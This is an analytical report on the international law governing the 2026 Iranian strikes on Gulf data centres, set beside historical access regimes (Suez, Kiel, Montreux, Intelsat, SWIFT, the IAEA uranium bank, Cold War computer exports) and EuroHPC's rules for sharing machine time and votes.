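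The military advantage must be concrete when the attack takes place. If an army keeps copies of its files in three cities, destroying one copy gains little. UNIDIR says that attackers should disregard such backups when deciding whether an advantage exists. Just Security takes a similar view, but counts the backups when the attacker later weighs the advantage against civilian harm. Disregarding backups at the first step makes sense, because otherwise an army could make its servers immune from attack just by copying them.

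If there is doubt about whether an object is civilian, the attacker must presume that it is. The Pentagon instructs commanders to do this in its own Law of War Manual. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) points out that an attacker must also do everything feasible to verify the target beforehand. If Iran struck to find out what the buildings did, it broke this rule, even if evidence of American use appears later.

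Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, call the Iranian strikes likely war crimes but say there is too little information to judge the strikes on Tehran. Iran's own explanation gives some support for treating the two sets of strikes differently. Just Security is more cautious, saying that the Amazon strikes were unlawful if the sites had no present or planned military use. It otherwise leaves the matter open because so few facts are public. A war crimes prosecutor would also need to prove what the Iranian commanders knew.

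The same test applies to Bank Sepah. Paying soldiers helps an army to exist but is far removed from the fighting. American doctrine also counts objects that sustain a war effort as military objectives, a reading many other states reject. If the United States relied on that reading in Tehran, it would have trouble objecting to an attack on a data centre that handled payroll for American troops.

### An army, a bank and a hospital in one building

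Suppose a tenth of the servers in a data centre rank targets for an army, half hold a bank's accounts, and the rest hold hospitals' patient records. On the prevailing view, the army's use makes the whole building a military objective, because an attacker cannot destroy a few servers without endangering the others. An attack is still unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. This is the rule of proportionality, and lawyers disagree about what counts as harm.

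The United States and Israel hold that the civilian parts of an indivisible target do not count separately. On this view, the attacker may ignore the destruction of the bank's and the hospitals' servers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the attacker must count that destruction. Lawyers also disagree about whether the lost data counts, because they have not agreed that data is an "object".

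Both views require the attacker to consider people in and around the building, and patients who would foreseeably die because doctors could not read their records. Neither gives weight to mere inconvenience. Just Security says that locking customers in Dubai out of their accounts would matter only if it led to physical harm, such as severe hunger. The March banking failures, though widespread, would therefore have had little effect on the legal calculation.

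Moffet and Travers take a stricter view. They argue that an attack on a shared building risks being indiscriminate because a bomb or drone cannot single out the military servers. An attack is indiscriminate if it is not directed at a specific military target or if its effects cannot be confined to one. Their argument conflicts with the prevailing view that the building is a single target. It is stronger on proportionality, since a data centre may also run software for water and electricity supplies.

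An attacker must also choose a less harmful method if one is feasible. It might hack the army's servers, or hit only the hall that contains them. But outsiders rarely know which hall that is, or which hospitals depend on the building, and the law requires an attacker to consider only the harm it can foresee. The provider's secrecy about its customers therefore weakens the protection of those who most need it, such as hospitals.

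### Whether the Gulf states were neutral

According to Just Security, Iran's bombardment itself began an armed conflict with the Emirates and Bahrain. The law of armed conflict therefore governed how Iran fought there, but this does not imply that Iran had any right to use force in those countries, a question Just Security does not address.

If both states were neutral when the war began, as they said, Iran could lawfully use force on their territory only against enemy military use that they had failed to stop. The American bases gave Iran an argument for attacking those bases, but not for attacking a commercial building elsewhere unless American forces were using that too. If RUSI is right about how little Iran knew, Iran could not have given the hosts convincing evidence of such use beforehand.

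If hosting the bases had made the two states parties to the war, Iran would not have needed to show that they had failed in their duties as neutrals. But whether or not they were neutral, Iran had to show that each data centre was a military objective. A country's neutrality affects whether a belligerent may fight there, but losing it does not turn a civilian building into a target.

Iran has since tried to dictate which companies its neighbours may host. In October 2026 the speaker of its parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority". AhlulBayt News Agency's *Ghalibaf warns regional governments against aiding AI firms linked to attacks* quotes a post in which he warned governments, funds and firms to give "no finance, equity, land and energy" to any AI or data company that aided invasions. The law of neutrality would let Iran demand that a neutral state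 stop live targeting from its territory, but not that Dubai refuse land to a company because of what the company does in Virginia. Even Britain's blacklist of 1916 bound only British subjects, whereas Iran is threatening firms and governments over which it has no authority.

### Separate buildings, protected status and disclosure

Most legal writers conclude from the strikes that armies should keep their computing away from civilians'. States already have a duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control from attack. Moffet and Travers compare a shared data centre to a munitions factory in a residential area. Just Security describes three options: an army can avoid shared data centres altogether, use separate buildings or portable modules, or at least stay out of data centres that hold health or banking data. South Korea has a dedicated defence data centre, and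 North Korean attacks on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services. Microsoft reserves two cloud regions for the Pentagon, with data centres in Iowa and Virginia.

Israel objects that commercial clouds provide computing power and storage that state-owned data centres cannot match. Hickey and colleagues add that a company may be unable to separate a government's work from that of other customers when the government buys its ordinary products. Separating customers by software is cheaper than separating them physically, and Buzatu accepts strict compartments where full separation is not feasible. But software barriers protect data from other customers, not from a drone strike on the building. A dedicated building is also an obvious target, which is one reason companies say little about where theirs are.

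Separation might not have prevented the March strikes either, if Iran chose Amazon because it is American and economically important, but it would have removed Iran's stated justification. A host such as the Emirates, which has had easier access to American chips since July, could also impose separation as an access rule without judging which belligerent was right.

A more modest idea is to give some facilities protected status. The ICRC is developing a "digital emblem", a secure, machine-readable marker that would work online as the red cross does on an ambulance. It would identify the systems of hospitals and certain humanitarian organisations, and a prototype deployment was announced in July 2026. Hickey and colleagues acknowledge that it may not solve the problem of shared buildings. A hospital's marker would not protect an army's servers in the next rack, and a drone's pilot would not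 see it, as it is designed to warn hackers. Marking a whole building as civilian would work only if somebody could check that no army was using it. Hickey and colleagues also suggest that companies publicise the civilian nature of their sites, but an enemy has little reason to believe a provider that cannot see what its customers run.

A third proposal is to disclose more about where computing work runs. RUSI notes that most governments do not know in detail which critical services depend on which data centres. AWS customers can choose a region and a zone, but a hospital that picks a zone does not learn whether an army uses the same building. If it knew, it could move its systems or keep a second copy of them abroad.

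Providers object that a list of who uses which building would help an enemy choose targets. Work also moves between buildings as demand changes, so any list would soon be out of date. A narrower rule would avoid part of this problem by having the provider tell the host government in confidence which buildings accept military work, and promise hospitals and banks space in the others. Armies would probably resist even that, because the host government would then know where their systems were and could come under pressure to shut them down.

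Gulf governments have so far paid more attention to protecting the buildings. The Emirates is considering spreading its planned AI campus across the country, with some sites underground and interceptors to shoot down drones and missiles, according to a Reuters report cited in BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*. In October, analysts told EnterpriseAM that work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf had generally continued despite a sharp rise in insurance costs (*Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure*, 2026). OpenAI, which had agreed to be the Emirati campus's first tenant, had still not signed a lease in September, according to The Wall Street Journal.

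## Rules of access to canals, satellites, bank messaging and nuclear fuel

When Iran struck the Gulf data centres in March 2026, no treaty set out who could use them in wartime or who could cut off an army that did. Governments have written such rules for other resources that many countries need and few control, and the rule with the strongest court was one of the shortest-lived. The useful questions about each rule are who wrote it, who could suspend access, who could complain and where, and what happened to it during war or rivalry.

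### The Suez Canal

Nine powers signed the *Convention Respecting the Free Navigation of the Suez Maritime Canal* in Constantinople in October 1888, six years after Britain had occupied Egypt. They promised that the canal would "always be free and open, in time of war as in time of peace", to merchant ships and warships of every flag. The promise applied even if the Ottoman Empire, formally Egypt's sovereign, was itself at war. Belligerents could send warships through the canal, but they could not fight in it or blockade it. Normally, they also could not land troops there or keep warships in its ports for more than 24 hours.

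The convention gave nobody a right to suspend passage, provided few ways to complain, and gave no court a role. The signatories' representatives in Egypt had to meet once a year, or whenever three of them asked, and warn the Egyptian government of any danger to free passage. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Convention of Constantinople*, the powers did not invite Egypt to the negotiations and Egypt did not sign, although its government had to carry out most of the terms.

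Britain controlled the canal in practice until 1956, and the rule worked well while Britain was at peace. In 1904 part of the Russian fleet passed through on its way to fight Japan, Britain's ally. In 1935 Italy sent troops through to invade Ethiopia, even though Britain supported the League of Nations' sanctions against Italy.

The convention worked much less well when Britain was at war. In 1914 some German merchant ships took refuge in the canal's ports. The authorities made them leave, and British warships captured them outside. Britain's highest prize tribunal later held that the convention protected ships passing through, not ships that stayed in port. That is a fair reading of the text, but German ships could not safely pass through either, because the British navy was waiting at both ends. In the Second World War, too, the canal was in practice open to only one side.

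Egypt went further after the 1948 war, keeping Israeli ships out of the canal and searching other ships for goods bound for Israel. It relied on article 10, which allows measures for the defence of Egypt. The argument was weak, because article 10 overrides four other articles but not the promise of free passage in article 1, and article 11 bars defensive measures from interfering with the free use of the canal. Israel complained to the UN Security Council, which called on Egypt in September 1951 to end the restrictions. Egypt did not comply, and in 1954 the Soviet Union vetoed a second resolution.

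From 1967 to 1975 the Suez Canal was closed to everyone because the Egyptian and Israeli armies faced each other across it. Israeli ships began to use it in 1979, after the two countries made peace. Their treaty based Israel's right of passage on the 1888 convention, which Egypt could have honoured during the previous thirty years but had not.

### The Kiel Canal and the *Wimbledon*

The Kiel Canal crosses northern Germany and links the North Sea to the Baltic. The victors of the First World War set its access rule in the Treaty of Versailles. Germany had to keep the canal open on equal terms to the ships of all nations "at peace with Germany", so it could exclude only its enemies. If Germany broke the rule, "any interested Power" could take it to an international court.

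On 21 March 1921 the English steamship *Wimbledon*, chartered by a French company, arrived at the Kiel Canal with 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores for the Polish naval base at Danzig. The canal's director refused it passage because Germany was neutral in the war between Poland and Soviet Russia, and German neutrality orders banned the transit of arms to either side. The fighting had stopped the previous autumn, but the orders were still in force. After 11 days the ship took the longer route around Denmark.

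Britain, France, Italy and Japan sued Germany. In the *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923), the Permanent Court of International Justice let all four proceed, although some had lost no money, because each had a merchant fleet that might need the canal. Germany argued that no state could sign away its rights as a neutral in advance. The judges replied that making treaties is a use of sovereignty, and that one state's neutrality order could not override a treaty. They added that the treaty had rules for wars involving Germany, so it would also have covered wars between other countries if those were meant to be an exception.

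Neutrality law did not oblige Germany to stop the ship either. Belligerents' warships and cargoes of arms had long passed through the Suez and Panama canals, and nobody had accused the states that controlled them of breaking neutrality. The ruling helps users only where a host state has promised open access, and no state has promised this for data centres.

The court awarded France 140,749 francs on the charterer's behalf, 29 months after the ship was turned away. Germany apparently never paid, because the Allied commission in charge of its reparations would not release the money. In November 1936 Germany renounced the Versailles rules on its waterways, ending a regime that had lasted less than 17 years, and the other powers did little more than protest. The regime's legal remedy had worked about as well as such remedies do, but Germany had accepted the rules only because it had lost a war.

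### The Turkish Straits

Ships travelling between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean have to pass through two straits in Turkey. An international commission supervised the straits from the 1920s. In 1936 ten states met at Montreux in Switzerland and handed the commission's work to Turkey.

The *1936 Convention Regarding the Regime of the Straits*, usually called the Montreux Convention, treats merchant ships and warships differently. Merchant ships of any country may pass in peacetime, and also in a war in which Turkey is neutral. States without a Black Sea coast may keep only a limited tonnage of warships in that sea, for no more than 21 days at a time. The convention also sets out in advance what happens in war:

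- If Turkey is neutral, warships of the countries at war may not pass, except to return to their bases or in a few cases connected with the League of Nations. Other countries' warships may still pass.
- If Turkey is at war, it decides which warships may pass.
- If Turkey believes that it is in imminent danger of war, it may also decide. But it must stop if two-thirds of the League's Council and a majority of the signatories find its measures unjustified.

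The last provision is the only real check on Turkey, but the League has not existed since 1946. De Waal (2026), in *Managing Montreux*, a study for the think tank Carnegie Europe, notes that the UN would presumably take over the League's role, but nobody knows which part of the UN would do so. In practice, a state that objects to a Turkish decision can complain only to Turkey or to other governments.

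Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Three days later, Turkey's foreign minister called the fighting a "full-fledged war", which brought into force the convention's rules for wars in which Turkey is neutral. On 28 February, Turkey announced restrictions on Russian and Ukrainian warships. It did more than the convention required. According to de Waal, it reached verbal understandings that Russia would not send ships back to their Black Sea bases and that NATO countries from outside the region would keep their warships out. Turkish officials estimate that up to 30 Russian ships could have claimed the right to return. Turkey also refused a Russian request to send in four warships.

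A Lawfare article argued that a total ban breaks the convention, which guarantees passage to the warships of countries that are not at war. That is correct on the text. But Turkey avoided a formal ban and instead "warned" governments not to send ships, and they mostly complied. As with the White House's request to OpenAI in 2026, there was no formal refusal to challenge.

Both sides in the war had reasons to accept the arrangement. Ukraine had a much smaller navy, and the absence of Russian reinforcements helped it hold Odesa, its main port. Russia lost those reinforcements but avoided having NATO fleets nearby. Any ships it sent in might also have been trapped there, exposed to Ukrainian attacks. Turkey also applied the rule to Ukraine, with which it sympathised. In January 2024 it refused passage to two minehunters that Britain had given to Ukraine, because they now belonged to a country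 at war.

Turkey's enforcement has been questioned. The Soviet Union complained after the Second World War that Turkey had let through German naval auxiliaries disguised as merchant ships. De Waal quotes a ship-tracking expert who believes that Turkey ignored Russian civilian vessels carrying weapons until about 2025. Merchant ships' freedom of passage also covers Russia's "shadow fleet" of old tankers and, Ukraine says, ships carrying grain from occupied Ukrainian territory.

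Dissatisfied states have found the convention hard to replace. Stalin complained in 1945 that it let Turkey keep "a hand on Russia's throat", and his British and American allies expressed sympathy, but the powers could not agree on new terms. His pressure on Turkey helped to drive it into NATO. Any signatory may withdraw on two years' notice, which would lead to a new conference. None has, probably because each could end up with a worse treaty.

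### Intelsat

In the early 1960s the United States had the technology and rockets to run a satellite service alone. It wanted a quick success in its space race with the Soviet Union, and it did not want the telephone company AT&T to build a private system for rich countries only. In 1964 it founded Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members paid for the satellites in proportion to their use and received a return on their investment.

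Votes in Intelsat also followed use. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the founders measured use by long-distance telephone traffic and counted American calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico, which enlarged the American share. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. On fourteen kinds of important decision it also needed another 12.5 per cent, which it could not get without some European support. After 60 days of deadlock, 8.5 per cent was enough for some of these decisions. This was exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan, so Europe could delay those decisions but not block them indefinitely.

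The 1964 terms were temporary, and the Americans had promised to negotiate permanent ones later, when everyone expected their technical lead to have shrunk. The new terms took effect in 1973. They capped the American share at 40 per cent, however much the country used the satellite system, and took management of the system away from Comsat, the American company that had run it. They also added an assembly in which each state had one vote. The United States had accepted less power later in return for speed and control over early decisions, such as which type of satellite to build. Forethought concedes that a country whose lead was growing might refuse such a bargain, and American companies' share of AI computing has been growing.

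Intelsat's permanent treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), opens with a UN principle that satellite communication should be available to all nations "on a global and nondiscriminatory basis". Members could expel a state that broke the agreement, and disputes could go to arbitration. Shortly before Intelsat became a private company in 2001, SpaceNews reported that Intelsat's board had moved to set up a tribunal to decide whether a bill before the US Congress would break the agreement. If the tribunal had found a breach and Washington had not remedied it, the United States could have been expelled from an organisation it had founded. Congress passed its law on Intelsat's privatisation in 2000, and the United States remained a member.

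Rivalry did Intelsat little harm at first. The Soviet Union's alternative, Intersputnik, gave every member country one vote regardless of its share of the capital, and stayed small. War was also an easier test for Intelsat than for the canals, because the leading armies had their own satellites. Competition from regional satellites and undersea cables later weakened Intelsat. It had to charge rich and poor countries the same prices, so when competition forced prices down in rich countries, they fell everywhere, and the rich members lost interest in paying for the system. Intelsat (2025) announced that its shareholders had approved a takeover by SES, a satellite company based in Luxembourg.

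### SWIFT

SWIFT, the bank messaging service, belongs to the banks that use it. About 2,400 shareholders elect its board of 25 directors. Belgian law governs the company, and a group of mostly Western central banks oversees it. Since 2012 a wider forum has included the central banks of China, India and Russia. Formally, SWIFT's regime is the most international of those discussed here.

SWIFT's owners, however, do not have the final say on who may use it. In March 2012 the European Union barred companies such as SWIFT from serving Iranian banks on its sanctions list. SWIFT cut off some 30 banks, according to DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012). SWIFT's chief executive called this an "extraordinary and unprecedented step" (SWIFT, 2012). Many of the banks returned in January 2016, after Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme.

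In the second Iranian case, the United States left the nuclear agreement in 2018, restored its own sanctions, and warned SWIFT that it could become a target of them. The European Union still supported the agreement and had a statute forbidding European companies to comply with the American sanctions. SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks that November anyway. SWIFT says on its website that it did so "in the interest of the stability and integrity of the wider global financial system". On the same page, it says that it "has no authority to make sanctions decisions" and cannot choose between the sanctions of different jurisdictions. These two positions are hard to reconcile, and the explanation does not mention the American threat.

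The banks also had different remedies in the two cases. A bank on the EU's list could sue in the EU's courts, and in 2013 Bank Mellat won a judgment annulling its listing. The bank stayed on the list while the EU appealed. It came off in January 2016 because of the nuclear agreement, a month before the appeal failed. A bank that SWIFT suspended in 2018 had no EU listing to challenge.

After Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect some Russian banks in March 2022, more in June, and others in 2025. The EU initially spared Sberbank, the largest, and left Gazprombank connected in 2022 because European buyers used it to pay for gas. Russia's central bank had a seat on SWIFT's oversight forum throughout, which gave it information and a chance to speak, but no vote on the disconnections.

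Russia had begun building a domestic messaging system after threats of exclusion from SWIFT in 2014, and China has its own payment system, but neither has come close to replacing SWIFT. SWIFT easily survived the exclusions, but its claim to be a "neutral utility" lost credibility, at least among banks in countries that might be excluded next.

### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

Most nuclear power stations run on low-enriched uranium, and only a few countries sell enrichment. A country that buys from them could lose its supply in a political quarrel. It could avoid that risk by building its own enrichment plant, but such a plant can also make material for bombs. In December 2010 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, approved a reserve of low-enriched uranium to give countries less reason to build their own plants. Donors including the American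 investor Warren Buffett, the United States, the European Union and the United Arab Emirates gave about $150 million, and Kazakhstan agreed to host the reserve. It holds up to 90 tonnes, enough to run one large reactor for about three years.

The IAEA set the conditions for selling uranium from its fuel bank before it had bought any. A country must have lost its supply in exceptional circumstances and be unable to replace it on the market or from another government. It must have an agreement in force opening all its peaceful nuclear activities to IAEA inspection. The IAEA must also have found no diversion of nuclear material in the country, and its board must not be considering any problem with the country's inspections. The country can buy the uranium at the market price if the IAEA's director general decides that it meets these conditions. The buyer's foreign policy is not one of the criteria,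 and the donors cannot veto a sale.

These are the clearest criteria of any regime here, but no country is known to have used them. Power companies usually hold their own stocks and sign long contracts with several suppliers, so a complete loss of supply is rare. The bank's uranium must also still be made into fuel rods for a particular type of reactor, so it would be of little use to a country that had lost its fuel manufacturer. Changing manufacturers can take many years, as it did when Ukraine qualified an American replacement for Russian fuel. Deliveries from landlocked Kazakhstan would normally cross Russia or China, with which the IAEA signed transit agreements. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa were among six countries that abstained in 2010, partly because they feared that suppliers would use the bank as a reason to press others to give up enrichment.

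A reserve kept for emergencies may be useful even if nobody draws on it. But because nobody has drawn on this one, we don't know whether the director general would release uranium to a country that a major donor wanted to punish.

### American computers in the Soviet Union

Governments have also tried to control computing after selling it. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies agreed through a committee called CoCom on which goods not to sell to communist countries. In 1974 President Nixon loosened the American rules on computers. The declassified CIA file *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976) contains the decision and its technical annexes. Computers that processed up to 32 million bits a second, four times the previous limit, could now be exported to those countries under a simplified procedure. The United States would review more powerful computers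 case by case and approve them only for "demonstrably peaceful applications".

The conditions required the buyer to sign a promise of peaceful use, give the seller's staff the right to enter the computer centre, and report any significant change. The seller had to visit every month, or every three months for less powerful computers, to check that the computer had not been moved and was still being used for its approved purpose. It then reported to the authorities that had issued the licence.

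An opinion article reproduced in OODA Loop's *The global chip war could turn into a cloud war* goes further, claiming that Soviet buyers could use American supercomputers only for weather forecasting, had to accept "permanent foreign monitors", and even handed over data for American intelligence to analyse. It gives no dates or contracts. The 1974 policy called for visits, and the best-documented offer of resident staff failed. *Time* reported in 1977 that the manufacturer, Control Data, had promised that its own technicians would tend a Cyber 76 in Moscow and that the machine would raise an alarm if anyone changed its task. The Soviet Union wanted the $13 million machine for a UN weather programme. The Carter administration refused the licence because a related model interpreted satellite data and broke codes for the American government. Resident monitors may have been a condition of some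 later sales, but the offer of them did not persuade the Pentagon in this case.

The inspections had limits. Officials wrote in the CIA file that Commerce had no "major and systematic means" of uncovering deliberate diversion, and that more than half of its cases had begun with information from the trade. A GAO audit criticised the control of seismic equipment licensed for Soviet oil exploration in 1970, because its processors could also help to find submarines. A visitor could confirm that a machine was in the right building without knowing what its results were for. The Soviet Kama River truck factory used an IBM computer licensed by Washington, and its trucks later carried soldiers into Afghanistan.

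The US government could waive its own safeguards. In October 1976 the White House approved a Control Data sale to China that did not meet them, because the secretary of state thought the sale served American foreign policy. In 1978 Carter cancelled the sale of a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS because Moscow had put dissidents on trial, a reason unrelated to how TASS would use the computer. Control Data's chief executive had already complained about the Pentagon's "inconsistent" reviews, according to Phenomenal World's *Supercomputer* (2021). In its 1979 export law, Congress told officials to consider a technology's potential military uses rather than what the buyer intended to do with it, so accepting inspections no longer helped an honest buyer much.

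Soviet access to Western computers improved when relations with the West did. *U.S. OKs Mainframe Sale to Soviets* (Los Angeles Times, 1990) reported that in August 1990 the U.S. Commerce Department licensed the sale of six Control Data mainframes, worth $32 million, for safety work on Soviet civilian reactors. They were the most powerful computers the West had ever sent to the Soviet Union.

### What went with survival

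| Regime | Who wrote the rule | Who could suspend access | Where to complain | What happened under strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suez Canal, 1888 | Nine powers, without Egypt | Nobody on paper; whoever held the canal in practice | Signatories' agents in Egypt; later the Security Council | Closed to Britain's enemies in both world wars and to Israel until the 1970s |
| Kiel Canal, 1919 | The victors of the First World War | Germany, but only against its enemies | An international court, open to any interested state | Germany lost in court in 1923 and renounced the rule in 1936 |
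| Turkish Straits, 1936 | Ten states, including Turkey and the Soviet Union | Turkey, under rules for each kind of war | The League's Council, now defunct, on one point only | Still in force; restricted both sides' warships in 2022 |
| Intelsat, 1964 | The United States and its allies | The members together | Arbitration | Outlasted Soviet rivalry; became a private company in 2001 |
| SWIFT, 1973 | Its member banks | The EU by law; SWIFT itself in 2018 | EU courts, against an EU listing | Service survived; Iranian and Russian banks lost access |
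| Uranium bank, 2010 | The IAEA's board | The IAEA's director general, on fixed criteria | The IAEA | No known request |
| Computers for the Soviet Union, 1974 | The United States, with CoCom | The US government | Sellers, in Washington; buyers had no forum | Licences followed the state of relations |

The Montreux Convention held up best. The Suez rule required whoever controlled the canal to let enemy warships pass, which neither Britain nor Egypt did. The Montreux rule never requires this of Turkey. It also gave Russia and Ukraine something each wanted in 2022, and Turkey had helped to write it and wished to keep it. The Kiel rule did not require Germany to let enemy warships pass either, but Germany had no part in writing it and gained nothing from it.

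Courts and votes mattered less than one might hope. The Kiel regime had the best court and ended within a generation, while the Montreux regime remains in force after 80 years without a working forum. A seat in SWIFT's oversight did not protect Russian banks. Courts do have some use, since the *Wimbledon* judgment established a principle that lawyers still rely on, but a state willing to leave the treaty can ignore a ruling.

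Seven regimes are too few to establish much more than this. They are well-known cases rather than a random sample, and rules that collapsed early tend to leave few records. They also influenced one another. For example, the judges in the *Wimbledon* case relied on practice at Suez. The uranium bank has never faced a crisis, and Intelsat never faced a war like those that closed the canals. That leaves Montreux as the only clear case of a wartime rule that held between its users. Turkey stayed out of the fighting in nearly every war since 1936 that could have tested the rule, so nobody can tell how much of its success is due to the text rather than to Turkey's neutrality.

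A few cases can still disprove a general claim. SWIFT shows that users who own a service can lose access to it, and Kiel shows that a right to sue does not guarantee that a rule will last. It is harder to test the claim that a rule survives when each rival would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. If a state breaks a rule, observers tend to infer that it had little to lose, so no breach counts as evidence against the claim. To test it on AI, someone would have to estimate in advance what Washington, Beijing and the host governments stand to lose from a given access rule, and then see who keeps it.

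## How pooled public computing is shared out and who votes

States that buy a computer together each have something to lose if the rules for sharing it break down, because each has paid for part of it. European governments have pooled money since 2018 through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a public body in Luxembourg that buys supercomputers with EU and national funds. Its most powerful machine, JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, ranked among the world's top ten in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

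### Machine time follows money

*Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173*, EuroHPC's current founding law, gives the EU machine time in proportion to what it paid, up to half of the time on the largest computers and 35 per cent on smaller ones. EuroHPC distributes this share to users across Europe. The rest belongs to the state where the computer stands or, if several states paid, to the group, which agrees on how to split it.

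The EU paid half of JUPITER's cost of about €500 million. If a machine funded this way ran for all 8,760 hours of a year, EuroHPC and Germany would each have 4,380 hours to distribute. Companies can buy time for ordinary commercial work at market prices, but only up to a fifth of the EU's share, or 876 hours.

Most of the EU's share is free to use. Universities, public bodies and small companies apply in open calls, and a committee of scientists ranks the proposals on what EuroHPC JU calls "scientific and technical excellence". Most users must publish what they learn, though small companies need not. The law also lets the governing board set aside time for projects that matter strategically to the EU. An October 2026 decision listed in EuroHPC JU's *Documents* gives time in 2027 and 2028 to Destination Earth, an EU project that simulates the planet's climate and weather.

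The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024) added "AI factories", which combine a supercomputer for training AI models with data storage and expert help. It reserves access for start-ups and small companies, and admits only proposals for "trustworthy and ethical" AI that are in line with the EU's values. It does not define these terms, so reviewers have far more discretion than the head of the IAEA has over the uranium bank.

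### Who votes on what

The board has one representative from the European Commission, who votes for the EU, and one from each participating state. Members must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, the EU always casts half of the votes as a single block, and how the other half is divided depends on the question.

| Decision | How the states' half is divided | What it takes to pass |
|---|---|---|
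| Conditions for using the EU's share; admitting or removing a member | Equally among all participating states | The EU and at least half of the states' votes |
| Planning purchases; choosing who hosts a machine | Among EU member states only | The EU and 55 per cent of those states, with 65 per cent of their population |
| Buying a particular machine; selling or transferring it later | By each state's contribution to that machine | 75 per cent of all votes |

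The Commission must agree to every decision but cannot pass one alone. Malta and Germany have equal votes on the conditions for using the EU's share, but a state that paid nothing towards a machine has no vote on selling it.

EU governments, not the board, change the law, and they do so in the Council. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026) records that all of them voted for the latest amendment, in a written procedure that took one day. Norway belongs to EuroHPC but not to the EU, so it had no vote.

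### Fifty, thirty and twenty

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures influence by how often a member's vote decides the result. A member scores one point for each combination of members that can pass a decision but would fail if that member dropped out. Its power is its share of all members' points.

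Suppose A has 50 per cent of the votes, B has 30 and C has 20, and a decision needs more than half. A can win with B, with C or with both, but B and C together have exactly 50 per cent, which is not enough. A is essential to all three winning combinations, while B and C are each essential only when they are A's sole partner. Counting the combinations in which each is essential gives three, one and one, so their shares of power are 60, 20 and 20 per cent. A can block any decision but cannot pass one alone, and B has no more power than C despite having ten more votes.

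| Votes needed | Winning combinations | Power of A, B and C (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | A+B, A+C, all three | 60, 20, 20 |
| 75 | A+B, all three | 50, 50, 0 |
| More than 80 | All three | 33, 33, 33 |

If a decision needs 75 per cent, A and C fall short with their combined 70, so C's vote never affects the outcome, even if C paid a fifth of the cost. Lowering the threshold to 70 would restore the result in the first row and give C formal influence.

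EuroHPC's rule for individual machines works like the second row. The EU is A, and two states that split the remaining cost 60 to 40 are B and C. A state can block the sale of a machine only if it holds more than a quarter of all the votes, which means it paid more than half of the states' combined contribution. The index treats every combination as equally likely, which is a weakness because real governments have regular allies. It also ignores the search for consensus before a vote, in which C can at least make its case.

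Now suppose that the machine is in C, and that A and B vote to admit a user whom C wants to keep out. Like state H in the invented case, C has the site and the staff, so if it turned the machine off, A could not keep it running, even though A is the strongest voter. EuroHPC owns its largest machines but leaves a national computing centre to run each one. The centre must provide access under a hosting agreement, and the EU's Court of Justice can rule on disputes about it. A ruling could hold the centre in breach, but it would come long after the user needed the machine, as one did for the *Wimbledon*.

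### Countries outside the EU

A country outside the EU can join EuroHPC if it is "associated" with either Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, or the Digital Europe Programme. An associated country has an agreement to take part in the programme and usually pays into it. The country must also contribute to EuroHPC, and the board must accept it. Norway and Iceland are members from the original list, which also named Turkey, Switzerland, Montenegro and North Macedonia on condition that they were associated. Non-EU members cannot host a machine or vote on who hosts one.

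Users do not need their government to be a member. A university in an associated country can apply for part of the EU's share, but one in a non-associated country such as Brazil can do so only if the board decides that the case is justified and takes the EU's interests into account. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* explains that British researchers kept access to some older machines after Brexit because an earlier EU research programme had paid for them. Britain has been associated with Horizon Europe since 2024, which, on the law's wording, makes its researchers eligible for the newer machines.

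The rules are tighter for "AI gigafactories", much larger facilities meant for training and running the most advanced models. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* created them in January 2026 as partnerships with private companies. The EU pays up to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and participating states must at least match this. Each receives machine time in proportion to its contribution. If the EU and the states both pay 17 per cent, they control about a third of the time and the companies sell the rest.

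Each gigafactory must have a public body made up of the European Commission and the states that helped pay for it. The operator needs this body's approval before agreeing to give access to foreign entities that might threaten the EU's security, interests or autonomy. The company that represents the partnership must be based in the EU and under EU control. A foreign country can sign a cooperation agreement that sets out how its firms may take part and use the facilities.

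No AI gigafactory existed in late 2026. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reported the call for bids on 30 July. According to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*, bids were due by 12 November and decisions by early 2027, and going from contract to operation could take up to 18 months. The EU could spend up to €5 billion, and national governments would bring the public total to €10 billion. Eighteen states joined the purchase. The Netherlands and Belgium did not, so they have no national share of the computing time, but their researchers can still apply for the EU's share.

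The European votes do not cover the chips. The Commission signed letters of intent to secure processors from three American companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. Under the November 2026 US rule on remote access, a gigafactory could need a US licence, as well as approval from its own public body, to rent a large number of these processors to a Chinese-owned company.

### From civilian machines to defence

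The 2021 law required EuroHPC's computers to "focus on civilian applications" but did not ban military use entirely. If the EU considers a case essential for its security and defence, EuroHPC's executive director must grant direct access when asked. The board sets the terms, and the law gives the host state no veto.

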